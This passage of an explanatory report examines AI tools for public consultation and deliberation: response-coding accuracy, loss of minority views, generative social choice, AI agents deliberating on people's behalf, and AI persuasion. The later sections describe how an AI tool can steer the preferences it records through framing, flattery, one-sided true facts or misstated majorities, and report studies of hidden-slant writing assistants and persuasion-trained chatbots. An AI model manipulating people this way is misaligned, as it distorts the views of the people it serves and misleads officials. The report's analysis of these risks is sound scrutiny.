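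Consult scored 0.76. If the tool and the reviewers had each assigned 100 labels, 76 would have matched. The government's announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 on a later consultation about the water industry, while human reviewers scored 0.74 against one another. The largest test used a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) again found that the tool agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with one another.

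A tool can agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other without reading better than they do. Suppose each reviewer departs from the most common reading 14% of the time, each in their own way. A tool that always gives the most common reading will match each reviewer 86% of the time, but two reviewers will match each other only about 74% of the time. A tool can therefore get a high score by being conventional, which is useful for common themes but not for an unusual argument.

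How a tool is tested also affects how accurate it appears. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that reviewers in the Scottish evaluation left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and that their corrections to the rest hardly affected which themes were most common. But a busy reviewer may accept a label they would never have chosen themselves. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (2025) therefore tested another tool both in live use, where reviewers corrected its output, and against people who hadn't seen that output, which is the fairer test of accuracy.

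Consult would probably save a lot of money whatever its exact accuracy. Initial testing suggested that it would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods, and the government estimates that analysing some 500 consultations a year currently costs about £20 million.

### Whether minority views survive

A good overall score can hide the complete loss of a minority view. Suppose reviewers assign 1,000 labels, 20 of which record an objection that few people raised. If the tool misses all 20 and gets everything else right, its F1 is 2 × 980 / (980 + 1,000), or 0.99. Checking that the most common themes stay in the same order won't reveal the loss either, because the objection ranked near the bottom.

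A rare objection, such as a warning that a rule would not work for one type of business, can be the most useful part of a consultation. People also choose whether to respond, so the number who make a point is a poor guide to how many people in the country agree with it.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries more directly. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, partly on how well it represented them, and the researchers used those ratings to train a smaller model to judge summaries. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The Department for Transport instead checked whether its tool was less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics. Both checks are necessary, because a tool can be as accurate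 for disabled people as for everyone else and still leave out an unpopular opinion.

Minority arguments can also be lost when a model merges them into a broader theme. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), a researcher compared GPT-5's coding of survey answers with their own. They said GPT-5 read too much into short answers and merged several of the researcher's themes into one that didn't fully capture the response, but they were still comfortable using it for the remaining answers.

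The choice of model can affect what officials see. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops that accept food stamps must stock. The models were 91–96% accurate at identifying whether a comment supported or opposed the rule. But when they described its main argument in their own words, all four gave the same theme for only 1.4% of comments. With an expert list of 17 categories, agreement among all four rose to 29.9%, and the models identified themes with 41–70% accuracy.

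In some of these disagreements, both labels are right. A convenience store worker wrote that requiring shops to display a minimum number of items would leave perishable food to spoil. One model labelled this "small store burden" and another "inventory waste". The low agreement is partly due to the instruction to choose one main argument. Still, an official who reads only the list of themes would see a complaint about burdens on shops or one about food waste, depending on the model.

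Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people read the comments the models disagree on. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives some support for this. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. So disagreement between models seems to identify the texts that need a human reader, but it can't reveal an argument that all the models miss. To check for missed arguments, officials could add a known number of responses making an unusual argument and see whether it appears in the results.

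### Similar wording, opposite preferences

Software can also group people directly by what they write. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Researchers can then treat each opinion as a point in space, cluster the points, and assume that people will like statements close to their own.

But closeness between embeddings mostly reflects wording. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) start with the opinion that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. They reverse it by changing "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". A standard embedding model gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original, but gave only 0.82 to a differently worded statement that laws should be free of religious influence.

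Blair and colleagues built 875 such tests from real participants' statements. In each, the model had to rate a reworded version of the person's opinion as closer to the original statement than a similarly worded version of the opposite opinion. Guessing would get 50% right. The best of four widely used models got 48%, and the others got between 6% and 27%.

On real data, the same models predicted which of two statements a person would prefer 58–65% of the time. They do better there because people who share an opinion often use the same words. Similarity is roughly the sum of a part that reflects opinion and a part that reflects wording, so the model ranks the right statement first only if

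(advantage in opinion) + (advantage in wording) > 0

On most real statements, both terms tend to point the same way. In the tests, the second is negative and usually outweighs the first.

Blair and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models on thousands of invented examples in which opinion and wording pointed in opposite directions. They also tried leaving the model alone and using participants' votes on a topic to learn which parts of the embedding mattered for that topic. The table shows the results for the best model, sentence-T5-XL:

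| Version | Real preferences predicted | Wording tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Trained on invented examples | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Adjusted using votes on the topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

The jump from 48% to 80% overstates how much the training helped, because the researchers used the same instructions to write the training examples and the tests. The gain on real preferences was only 3.4 points. Votes helped much more, and about 50 comparisons from a topic were enough to beat the general training. So organisers who want to group people by their opinions should collect at least a few votes, even if everyone has already written an essay.

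### Generative social choice

Polis can only select statements that participants wrote, so a good compromise or a clear summary of one side's position can't appear in the result if nobody wrote it. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write new statements and a voting rule to choose a slate, a small set of statements that together represent the range of opinion. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, looks for one text that everyone can accept.

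It relies on two operations, which they call queries:

- **The discriminative query** takes a person's written answers and a statement and predicts how that person would rate the statement.
- **The generative query** takes a set of people and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating among them is as high as possible.

With r = 1, the generative query can return a statement that pleases one person without regard for anyone else. If r is the size of the whole set, the statement has to satisfy the least happy member, which tends to make it bland. The method uses a value in between, n/k for n people and a slate of k statements, because each statement should represent that many people.

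For 100 people and four statements, this gives 25 people per statement, and the method works as follows:

1. Write the statement whose 25th-highest rating among the 100 is as high as possible.
2. Predict everyone's rating of it, match it to the 25 people who like it most, and set them aside.
3. Do the same with the remaining 75 people, then with 50.
4. Write a statement for the last 25, who may have little in common.

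### Who is entitled to a statement

Fish and colleagues prove that, if both queries work perfectly, the slate meets a condition called balanced justified representation. The slate meets it if there is a way of matching people to its statements, n/k to each, that leaves no group with a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if, for some rating θ,

- it has at least n/k members,
- there is a statement, on the slate or not, that every member would rate at θ or higher, and
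- every member rates the statement they are matched to below θ.

Suppose 25 of the 100 people want a 20 mph limit throughout their town, and each would rate a statement saying so at 5 on a scale from 0 to 6. If all 25 rate every statement on the slate at 4 or lower, the slate fails however people are matched, because 25 people are enough to deserve one of the four statements and they would all prefer the one about the 20 mph limit. If only 15 people want the limit, they are too few to deserve a statement, however strongly they feel. This threshold depends on the length of the slate, so whoever chooses the length also determines which minorities the slate has to include. With seven statements instead of four, the threshold would fall to 100/7, or just over 14 people, and the 15 would qualify.

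The proof starts with the first of the 25 people whom the method sets aside. All 25 were available until then, so the generative query could have produced the 20 mph statement, whose 25th-highest rating was at least 5. The statement it did produce must therefore also have had a 25th-highest rating of at least 5. Everyone matched to that statement, including this person, rates it at 5 or higher, so the group wasn't ignored.

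The argument also shows that the condition is weak. It ensures that at least one member of the group is not poorly represented, but the other 24 of the 25 could still get statements they dislike, because once the method has set one member aside, the rest are too few to have a claim.

The slate is proportional because each statement must be matched to the same number of people. Without this requirement, two sides of 90 and 10 people could get one statement each, and a reader would think opinion was evenly divided.

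A language model can't read a million people's answers at once. Fish and colleagues prove that random samples of participants are enough to meet the condition with high probability, as long as the complexity of people's preferences is limited. The required sample size doesn't grow with the population, but the bound on it grows with at least the fourth power of the number of statements in the slate. Doubling the number of statements could therefore require at least 16 times as many people in each sample.

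### The abortion pilot

Fish and colleagues tested a version of the method in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the country's makeup by gender and 2020 vote, to write about abortion and rate five example statements.

GPT-4o predicted the ratings from a person's written answers and their ratings of the other examples. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on the scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, it ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 83.3% when the ratings came from two people rating the same statement, the comparison that determines who is matched to that statement.

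Writing for a subgroup was harder because GPT-4o was poor at finding people with similar views, although it wrote good statements for such groups. The researchers therefore used a clustering algorithm to find the groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each one, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Of the five statements in the resulting slate, three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated theirs below "well".

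That result is less impressive compared with the baseline. When GPT-4o read all the answers and wrote five statements in one go, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings, and three rated theirs below "well". A difference of six people in 100, on one topic, could be due to chance. The matching also raised both figures, because it used people's real ratings to give them a statement they liked. The average rating across all ten statements, regardless of matching, was only 2.74.

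The researchers looked for violations of the condition by checking whether people would have preferred a statement from the other slate. The largest group with a complaint about the new slate had five members, who gave the top rating to a baseline statement that would criminalise abortion in all cases. The largest group with a complaint about the baseline slate had nine. A violation requires a group of 20, so the test found none in either slate, but it covered only five alternatives of all the statements anyone could write.

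For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a stricter check that uses real votes instead of predictions. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation.

### Word budgets and prediction errors

The original method gives a group of 25 a whole statement and a group of 15 none. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice* (a sequel with the same main title), replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit for the whole slate. If 100 people share 200 words, each person controls two, so a group of 25 can have a 50-word statement and the 15 who want a 20 mph limit can have one of 30 words. Readers can judge how common a view is by how much space it takes up.

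They also worked out what happens to the guarantee when the queries make mistakes. There are four kinds:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- δ is how far the ratings of a newly written statement can fall short of the level requested.
- γ is the share of the possible supporters that a new statement is sure to win. If the best possible statement would win 40 people and γ is 0.8, the new one wins at least 32.
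- μ is the share of the word limit that the model effectively uses, since GPT-4o tends to write less than it is allowed.

The guarantee then applies only to groups at least 1/(γμ) times as large as otherwise required. Even in these groups, all members can receive statements they rate up to 2β + δ lower than the one they could have had.

If a group would normally need 25 people, γ is 0.8 and μ is 1, it now needs at least 25/0.8, rounded up to 32 people. If predictions can be off by one point and δ is 0, people who would all rate a missing statement at 5 could all get statements they rate at 3, because the method may overrate the statement it gives them by a point and underrate the missing one by a point. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a better result when ratings are this unreliable.

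β is the largest prediction error, so in the abortion pilot it was above the average error of 0.93. If the largest error is three points on a scale from 0 to 6, then 2β is 6 and the guarantee rules out nothing. In simulations with random errors, the method did much better than this worst case, so it may still work well in practice. But a proof that assumes perfect queries is weak evidence about a slate produced by a real model.

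Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE and ran it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with several simpler methods, including a single prompt asking GPT-4o to read all the texts and write a proportional slate. The table shows each method's average rating on a scale of 1 to 6, and how many of 100 other statements would have revealed that its slate ignored a large enough group.

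| Texts | Rating, PROSE | Rating, single prompt | Violations, PROSE | Violations, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19 | 65 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14 | 36 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10 | 39 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5 | 13 |

PROSE clearly beat the single prompt, but no people rated these slates. GPT-4o estimated how each author would have rated them, using a longer prompt than the one PROSE used to choose the statements. These estimates were only weakly correlated with the ones PROSE had used. This makes it less likely that PROSE was just optimising its own test score, but at least one of the two sets of estimates must predict people's ratings badly. The 100 other statements also came from PROSE's own run, which had already rejected many of them. A fair comparison would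 require asking the authors for their ratings, as the abortion pilot did with its second sample.

### When the data do not determine an answer

Polis fills in missing votes with averages, and generative social choice fills them in with predictions. Both methods can be reasonable, but people who see only the final result may not realise how much of it is estimated. A language model asked to combine preferences may also fill in missing ones without any sign of this in its output.

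Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models the rankings of a simulated group and asked how many members preferred one option to another. In some cases the rankings were complete. In others, people had ranked only part of the list, so the correct response was that the number couldn't be determined. The table shows how often each model was right, with 50 or 100 options:

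| Model | Complete, 50 | Complete, 100 | Incomplete, 50 | Incomplete, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 57% | 10% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 13% | 30% | 23% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models were wrong 60–100% of the time on incomplete rankings. Hosseini and colleagues warn that confidently stating a total in such cases creates an "artificial consensus that does not exist in the data".

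With 50 options, most of GPT-5.2's and Gemini's wrong answers came from assuming that anyone who ranked option a but not option b preferred a. This assumption is often sensible, because people tend to leave out the options they care about least, and a pollster might make it on purpose. The problem is that the models made it without saying so. In a related task, giving the models credit for answers that stated their assumption raised their scores by at most 17 percentage points.

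All four models date from 2025, and newer ones probably count better. Letting the models write and run code already eliminated the counting errors on complete data, but it didn't help them recognise unanswerable questions, because they wrote their assumptions into the code.

Offering "not enough information" as an answer worked better in a test on one person's partial preferences, where all four models then recognised every unanswerable question. But Claude chose that option too often, and its accuracy on hard questions that did have an answer fell from 100% to 33%.

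Organisers can avoid the problem by reporting a range. Suppose 45 of 100 people rank gas above wind, 35 rank wind above gas, and 20 rank neither. If nobody is indifferent, between 45 and 65 people prefer gas. An ordinary program can calculate this range without a language model. Because the range includes 50, the data don't show which option the majority prefers, and the organisers need to ask the other 20 people.

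## Sending AI agents to deliberate for people

Asking people again only works if they have time to answer. If they don't, an AI agent could argue or vote on their behalf. Unlike a simulated respondent, this AI representative acts for a particular person, who has told it what they want and can correct it.

### Augmented democracy

Researchers were already proposing software representatives in the 2000s. The best-known version is augmented democracy. César Hidalgo, a co-author of the Brazilian augmented-sample experiment, presented it at TED2018, according to MIT Media Lab's *Augmented Democracy*. Each citizen would have a "digital twin" that predicts how they would vote on bills before parliament. The twin would learn from surveys, the person's corrections and, with their consent, their reading and shopping habits.

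Hidalgo explains in *Augmented Democracy* that the aim is to get around people's limited time and attention. Madrid let its residents decide online how to spend tens of millions of euros, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Participation would presumably be even lower if people were asked to vote on hundreds of bills. Hidalgo wanted only unofficial, non-binding trials, and thought the technology of the time couldn't produce competent digital twins. The technology has since improved. In the Brazilian experiment, Gudiño-Rosero found that language models predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone backs the proposals of the candidate on their side of politics.

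But predicting votes on finished bills leaves out the discussion in which people change the bills. Newer systems also have the agents discuss the issue.

### From interview to policy

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested such a system at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. An agent interviews the person. It presents four priorities for, say, AI and privacy, asks how to divide a budget between them, and then asks two follow-up questions.
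2. The agent joins a text chat with four others, each representing someone different. Every agent sends one message per round.
3. A further model, the Policy Writer, drafts a budget after each round and revises it after the next. Its last draft is the result.

The agents have instructions not to claim that people hold views they didn't express, and not to accept proposals on their behalf. But an agent may change what it argues for if the discussion undermines the person's reasons. This gives it a lot of discretion, because it has to guess what would change that person's mind.

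Besides saving time, agents could discuss technical topics that most people would need training to follow. They could also read confidential information. A company that wants public input on its security rules can't show thousands of people its weaknesses, but it could show their agents. The agents then couldn't explain to the people they represent why they had changed position, so people would have to trust them. Anthis and colleagues tested neither of these uses.

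The researchers first had agents write rules for "swarms" of AI agents that work together. In all 1,000 simulated discussions, the agents agreed by the first round in which they were allowed to stop. The simulated people they represented then rated how well the rules reflected their views. They gave their own group's rules an average of 4.65 out of 5, but gave another group's rules 3.97. The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

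### What gives an agent influence

To measure influence, Anthis and colleagues compared the budget each person wanted with the one the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|) / 2

where p₁ to p₄ are the person's percentages and g₁ to g₄ are the group's. Suppose someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 15 and 25. The differences are 10, 0, 5 and 15, which add up to 30, so the similarity is 85. The formula halves the sum because every point taken from one priority turns up again in another.

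The main experiment consisted of 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people. The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, their speaking order and the models they ran on. They then ran another 6,000 discussions using only Google's Gemini models, which produced these effects:

| Change | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Writing 10 more words per message | +0.36 |
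| Being one step less cooperative on a 10-point scale | +0.34 |
| Stating the person's preferred percentages | +2.45 |
| Exaggerating those percentages | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later in the round | +0.44 |
| Arguing more analytically | No detectable effect |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.28 |

The main experiment found the same pattern for the instructions and speaking order. It used models from five companies, and the choice of model mattered more. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least.

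These effects look small, but so does the effect of having an agent at all. In the Gemini discussions, the average similarity was 75.0 for the person's own group and 68.8 for groups in which they had no agent, a difference of about 6 points. If the effect of length is linear, telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 adds another 3.4 points.

Some of this influence is reasonable. An agent that states percentages gives the Policy Writer a clear target, and someone who cares a lot about an issue may want a stubborn representative. It is harder to justify giving people more say because their agent spoke last or ran on a better model. Organisers could rotate the speaking order, limit message length and give everyone the same model, which would also make deliberate gaming harder.

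### The trial with people

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, using quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three processes in random order, on a different topic each time, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10.

| Process | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person discussed the budget with four AI personas | 7.6 |
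| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person and joined the discussion for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants also rated the agents as fairer than the single AI and about as fair as direct discussion. According to the abstract, the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from the most favourable of three satisfaction measures, and the effect sizes for the other two imply about 58% and 40%.

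Even in the direct discussion, the other four participants were AI personas, so the trial didn't compare agents with a discussion among people. When the researchers asked the human participants to imagine that comparison, their answers split about evenly.

The trial also doesn't show that agents capture collective preferences better. It measured satisfaction and fairness, and each group had only one real person and four invented ones, so there was no real collective preference to compare the budget with. To test this, researchers would have to have each agent represent a real person and compare the agents' budget with what those people wanted.

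Participants generally said that their agent had represented them accurately. But differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, so people may value taking part for its own sake. One wrote of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were more in favor of being represented. That could become a problem if everyone can choose their agent, because a group whose agents all refuse to compromise is unlikely to find a good budget.

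### What makes a good representative

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge an AI representative by its effect on the group's outcome. The representative can write something different from what the person would have written, as long as the outcome is equally good for the people involved.

Researchers tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, in which people criticise a draft statement before the system revises it. They trained language models to write the critiques in the participants' place. One participant accepted the idea of a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. A small trained model wrote only that it agreed with the draft, while a larger one reproduced the warning. When trained models replaced everyone's critiques, predicted approval of the revised statements fell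 little or not at all. But another model produced the approval scores, and no participants rated the new statements.

Untrained models did worse, and predicted approval fell significantly even when they replaced only one person's critique. But when a larger language model compared the new statements with the originals, the choice of model for a single replacement made little difference. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the system's tendency to disregard critiques that differ from the rest. A bad representative can therefore look adequate in such a comparison if the system would have disregarded the person's own critique anyway. Agents representing people with unusual views need a stricter test, such as whether those people recognise their own position in what the agent wrote. Jarrett and colleagues recommend their representatives only for simulations, not as substitutes for people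 in real decisions.

### Habermolt

*Habermolt* describes a public website where agents represent real people over a longer period. An agent interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory file. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges it has enough information. It writes an opinion for the user, ranks the statements other agents have proposed, and can add its own. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick a winning statement. It places each new statement in the middle of each user's ranking until their agent reconsiders. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

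By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions in the same discussion were suspiciously alike. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.75 when agents wrote from memory and 0.65 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Longer memory files didn't make opinions more distinctive. This suggests that the agents were partly giving the language model's usual answer instead of the user's. However, measures of text similarity also reflect wording, and only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic.

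The designers also compared ten ways of producing the final statement in ten discussions, with two language models as judges. The site's own method did best at representing the agents' opinions but scored only about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Prompting a single model to read all the opinions and "be specific" gave the most usable statements, but the judges' results differed widely on how representative these were. One judge chose the specific statement over a plain summary for 26% of agents, and the other did so for 87%. The designers conclude that there is a trade-off between representativeness and usefulness. That is plausible, since vague statements are easier to endorse, but for the "be specific" method the size of the trade-off depends almost entirely on the judge.

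Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. A correction changes only what the agent does next, so its mistakes in earlier discussions remain unless the user finds each one. A busier agent leaves more mistakes to find, and finding them takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### How well language models deliberate

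Even if agents start with the right opinions, their discussion may not resemble one between people. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compares the two using the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after a discussion, participants rate some 20 to 40 statements about the issue and rank a few policies. For each pair of participants, r_C is the correlation between their ratings and r_P is the correlation between their rankings. Then

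DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |r_C − r_P| over all pairs)

Suppose two people see an issue in much the same way (r_C = 0.6) but rank the policies quite differently (r_P = 0.2). Their score is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the discussion brings their rankings closer, so that r_P rises to 0.5, the score rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree equally about the issue and the policies score 1, the maximum. A group therefore scores high when its members differ on policy about as much as they differ in their reasons, even if they disagree widely on both.

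Flechtner reports 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between, to measure how much their answers changed without it. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones for politeness and giving reasons (2.94 and 2.98 out of 4). But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised their DRI by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala, discussion lowered their scores.

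The estimate for humans is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.026 to 0.196, so the agents' gain could be anywhere from a small fraction of the human gain to about the same size. The agents also had only two rounds of discussion, and the models date from 2025.

A bigger problem for judging AI representatives is that most of these agents didn't represent anyone. They all had the same instructions, and their answers were only about a third as varied as people's. Flechtner therefore ran a pilot of 60 discussions, giving each agent a viewpoint based on real assembly members' answers. The agents' starting positions were more varied than people's, but discussion still didn't raise the DRI. The agents came to agree more about the issue but not about the policies, whereas people had moved closer on both.

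Flechtner takes this as evidence that agents can't integrate different perspectives. But the agents were instructed to hold their viewpoint "consistently" in both the discussion and the survey, so they may just have been following instructions. An agent that keeps the policy preferences of the person it represents may be behaving correctly, even though a group of such agents will score poorly as deliberators.

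AI agents can also reach full agreement more often than the people they represent. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, starting each agent with the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the groups of DeepSeek agents in the model's ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode.

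The agents could agree and still be wrong. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with neutral words, the reasoning agents agreed on a wrong answer in 74% of groups. On the original puzzle, only 17% of the reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout the discussion. An agent that gives up a person's opinion that easily isn't representing that person, even though dropping a wrong answer is good when solving a puzzle.

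In a small, 20-person test on the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less than people did. If that result holds up, organisers can't correct for the bias by assuming that agents always agree too much.

### What the absent person misses

The main objection to AI representatives is that deliberation is supposed to help people learn and reconsider their views, and people who send an agent miss the chance to do either. This would apply even if the agents argued perfectly. An agent may concede to a good argument against a person's view while that person goes on believing it, in which case the result reflects a considered preference that nobody holds.

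The trial by Anthis and colleagues seems to offer some reassurance. Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after agents represented them. Being represented seems to have changed people's minds about 90% as much as taking part, though the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

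That probably gives the agents too much credit. No control group divided the same budget twice without a process in between, and few people would give exactly the same four percentages both times. Any such differences inflate both figures and make them look more alike. The interview may also have changed people's answers by making them think, since budgets also changed after the single-AI process, which involved an interview but no discussion.

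More importantly, participants in the trial followed each process and rated their satisfaction several times during it. Someone whose agent takes part in fifty discussions while they are at work would see almost none of the arguments, and wouldn't be allowed to see those on confidential topics. The 13.9-point figure is therefore of little help in judging the uses for which agents would save the most time. The researchers also didn't test whether people had learned anything or still held their new views later.

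Hidalgo answers that the results could start a public debate instead of replacing one. A newspaper might report how a "congress of avatars" would vote on immigration, and readers could argue about it. That works for unofficial trials, but if the result counts, the people being represented need to be involved before the decision. Each person's agent could report the strongest argument it encountered against their view and ask whether that changes their mind. This would take a few minutes per topic, so people could still take part in more discussions than they could attend, though not in hundreds. Researchers could randomly assign some people to get these reports and compare their private votes with those of people who had discussed the same topics themselves.

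## Checking for influence by the AI and manipulation by participants

An AI representative that tells someone the best argument against their view has to choose that argument, and its choice could inform the person or steer them. Any tool that talks to people while recording their preferences carries the same risk. Participants can also distort the result by submitting fake answers or tailoring real ones to suit the software.

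### How a tool can change the preference it records

People often construct a preference while answering, so whatever is in front of them at that moment can become part of the answer. Suppose an AI tool asks someone about the forced-return proposal. It could influence them in several ways:

- It frames the question around fairness to people who applied legally, and never mentions families who would have to separate.
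- It suggests a sentence slightly stronger than what the person thinks, and they accept it.
- It gives only facts that favour one side, all of them true.
- It flatters the person. Someone who hears that their first thought was insightful has less reason to reconsider it.
- It reports that "most participants" worry about fairness when 52% do, and the person goes along with the apparent majority.

A language model may be biased without anyone intending it, and the bias may differ from one topic to the next.

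### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI's suggested wording influences writers' opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant proposed a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore.

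Writers were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for whichever side their assistant favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on survey answers was d = 0.22 for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the negative one.

The effect on the texts was larger, at about d = 0.5. Part of that gap may exist because the survey question was a cruder measure, but some people probably accepted sentences they didn't fully believe. If so, an official who read only the texts would overestimate how far opinion had moved. Even people who spent four to six minutes writing were affected, so convenience wasn't the whole explanation.

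Few participants noticed the slant. Even when the assistant argued against their view, only about 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced. The experiment covered one topic, used a deliberately extreme slant, and didn't test whether the effect lasted.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes moved towards the AI's side by about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions had more effect than ready-written arguments, and that warning people about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, didn't prevent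 the shift. A disclaimer on a consultation website would therefore do little to protect participants from this influence.

### Chatbots that set out to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In total, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers told the models which side to argue and compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

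Models told to use facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, and training mattered more. The researchers trained a reward model to pick the reply most likely to change someone's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, and a sponsor with a modest budget could do the same.

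The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up led it to make more false claims without making it detectably more persuasive. So checking a tool's facts won't remove its influence, since a one-sided selection of true facts may work just as well.

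*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, describes similar experiments on elections. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that in the American experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

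Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the change GPT-4o produced remained a month later, and about a third of the change in the election experiments remained after more than a month.

These models were set up to persuade, unlike a well-designed interviewer. The neutral chatbot in Li and colleagues' reflection trial didn't push opinion in any particular direction. The persuasion results are better evidence of what a sponsor could do on purpose, or of what could happen if developers trained an interviewer to maximise a measure that happens to reward persuasion, such as agreement at the end.

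### When AI makes answers more alike

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions, and that AI-generated answers were more alike than human ones. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) cites both results.

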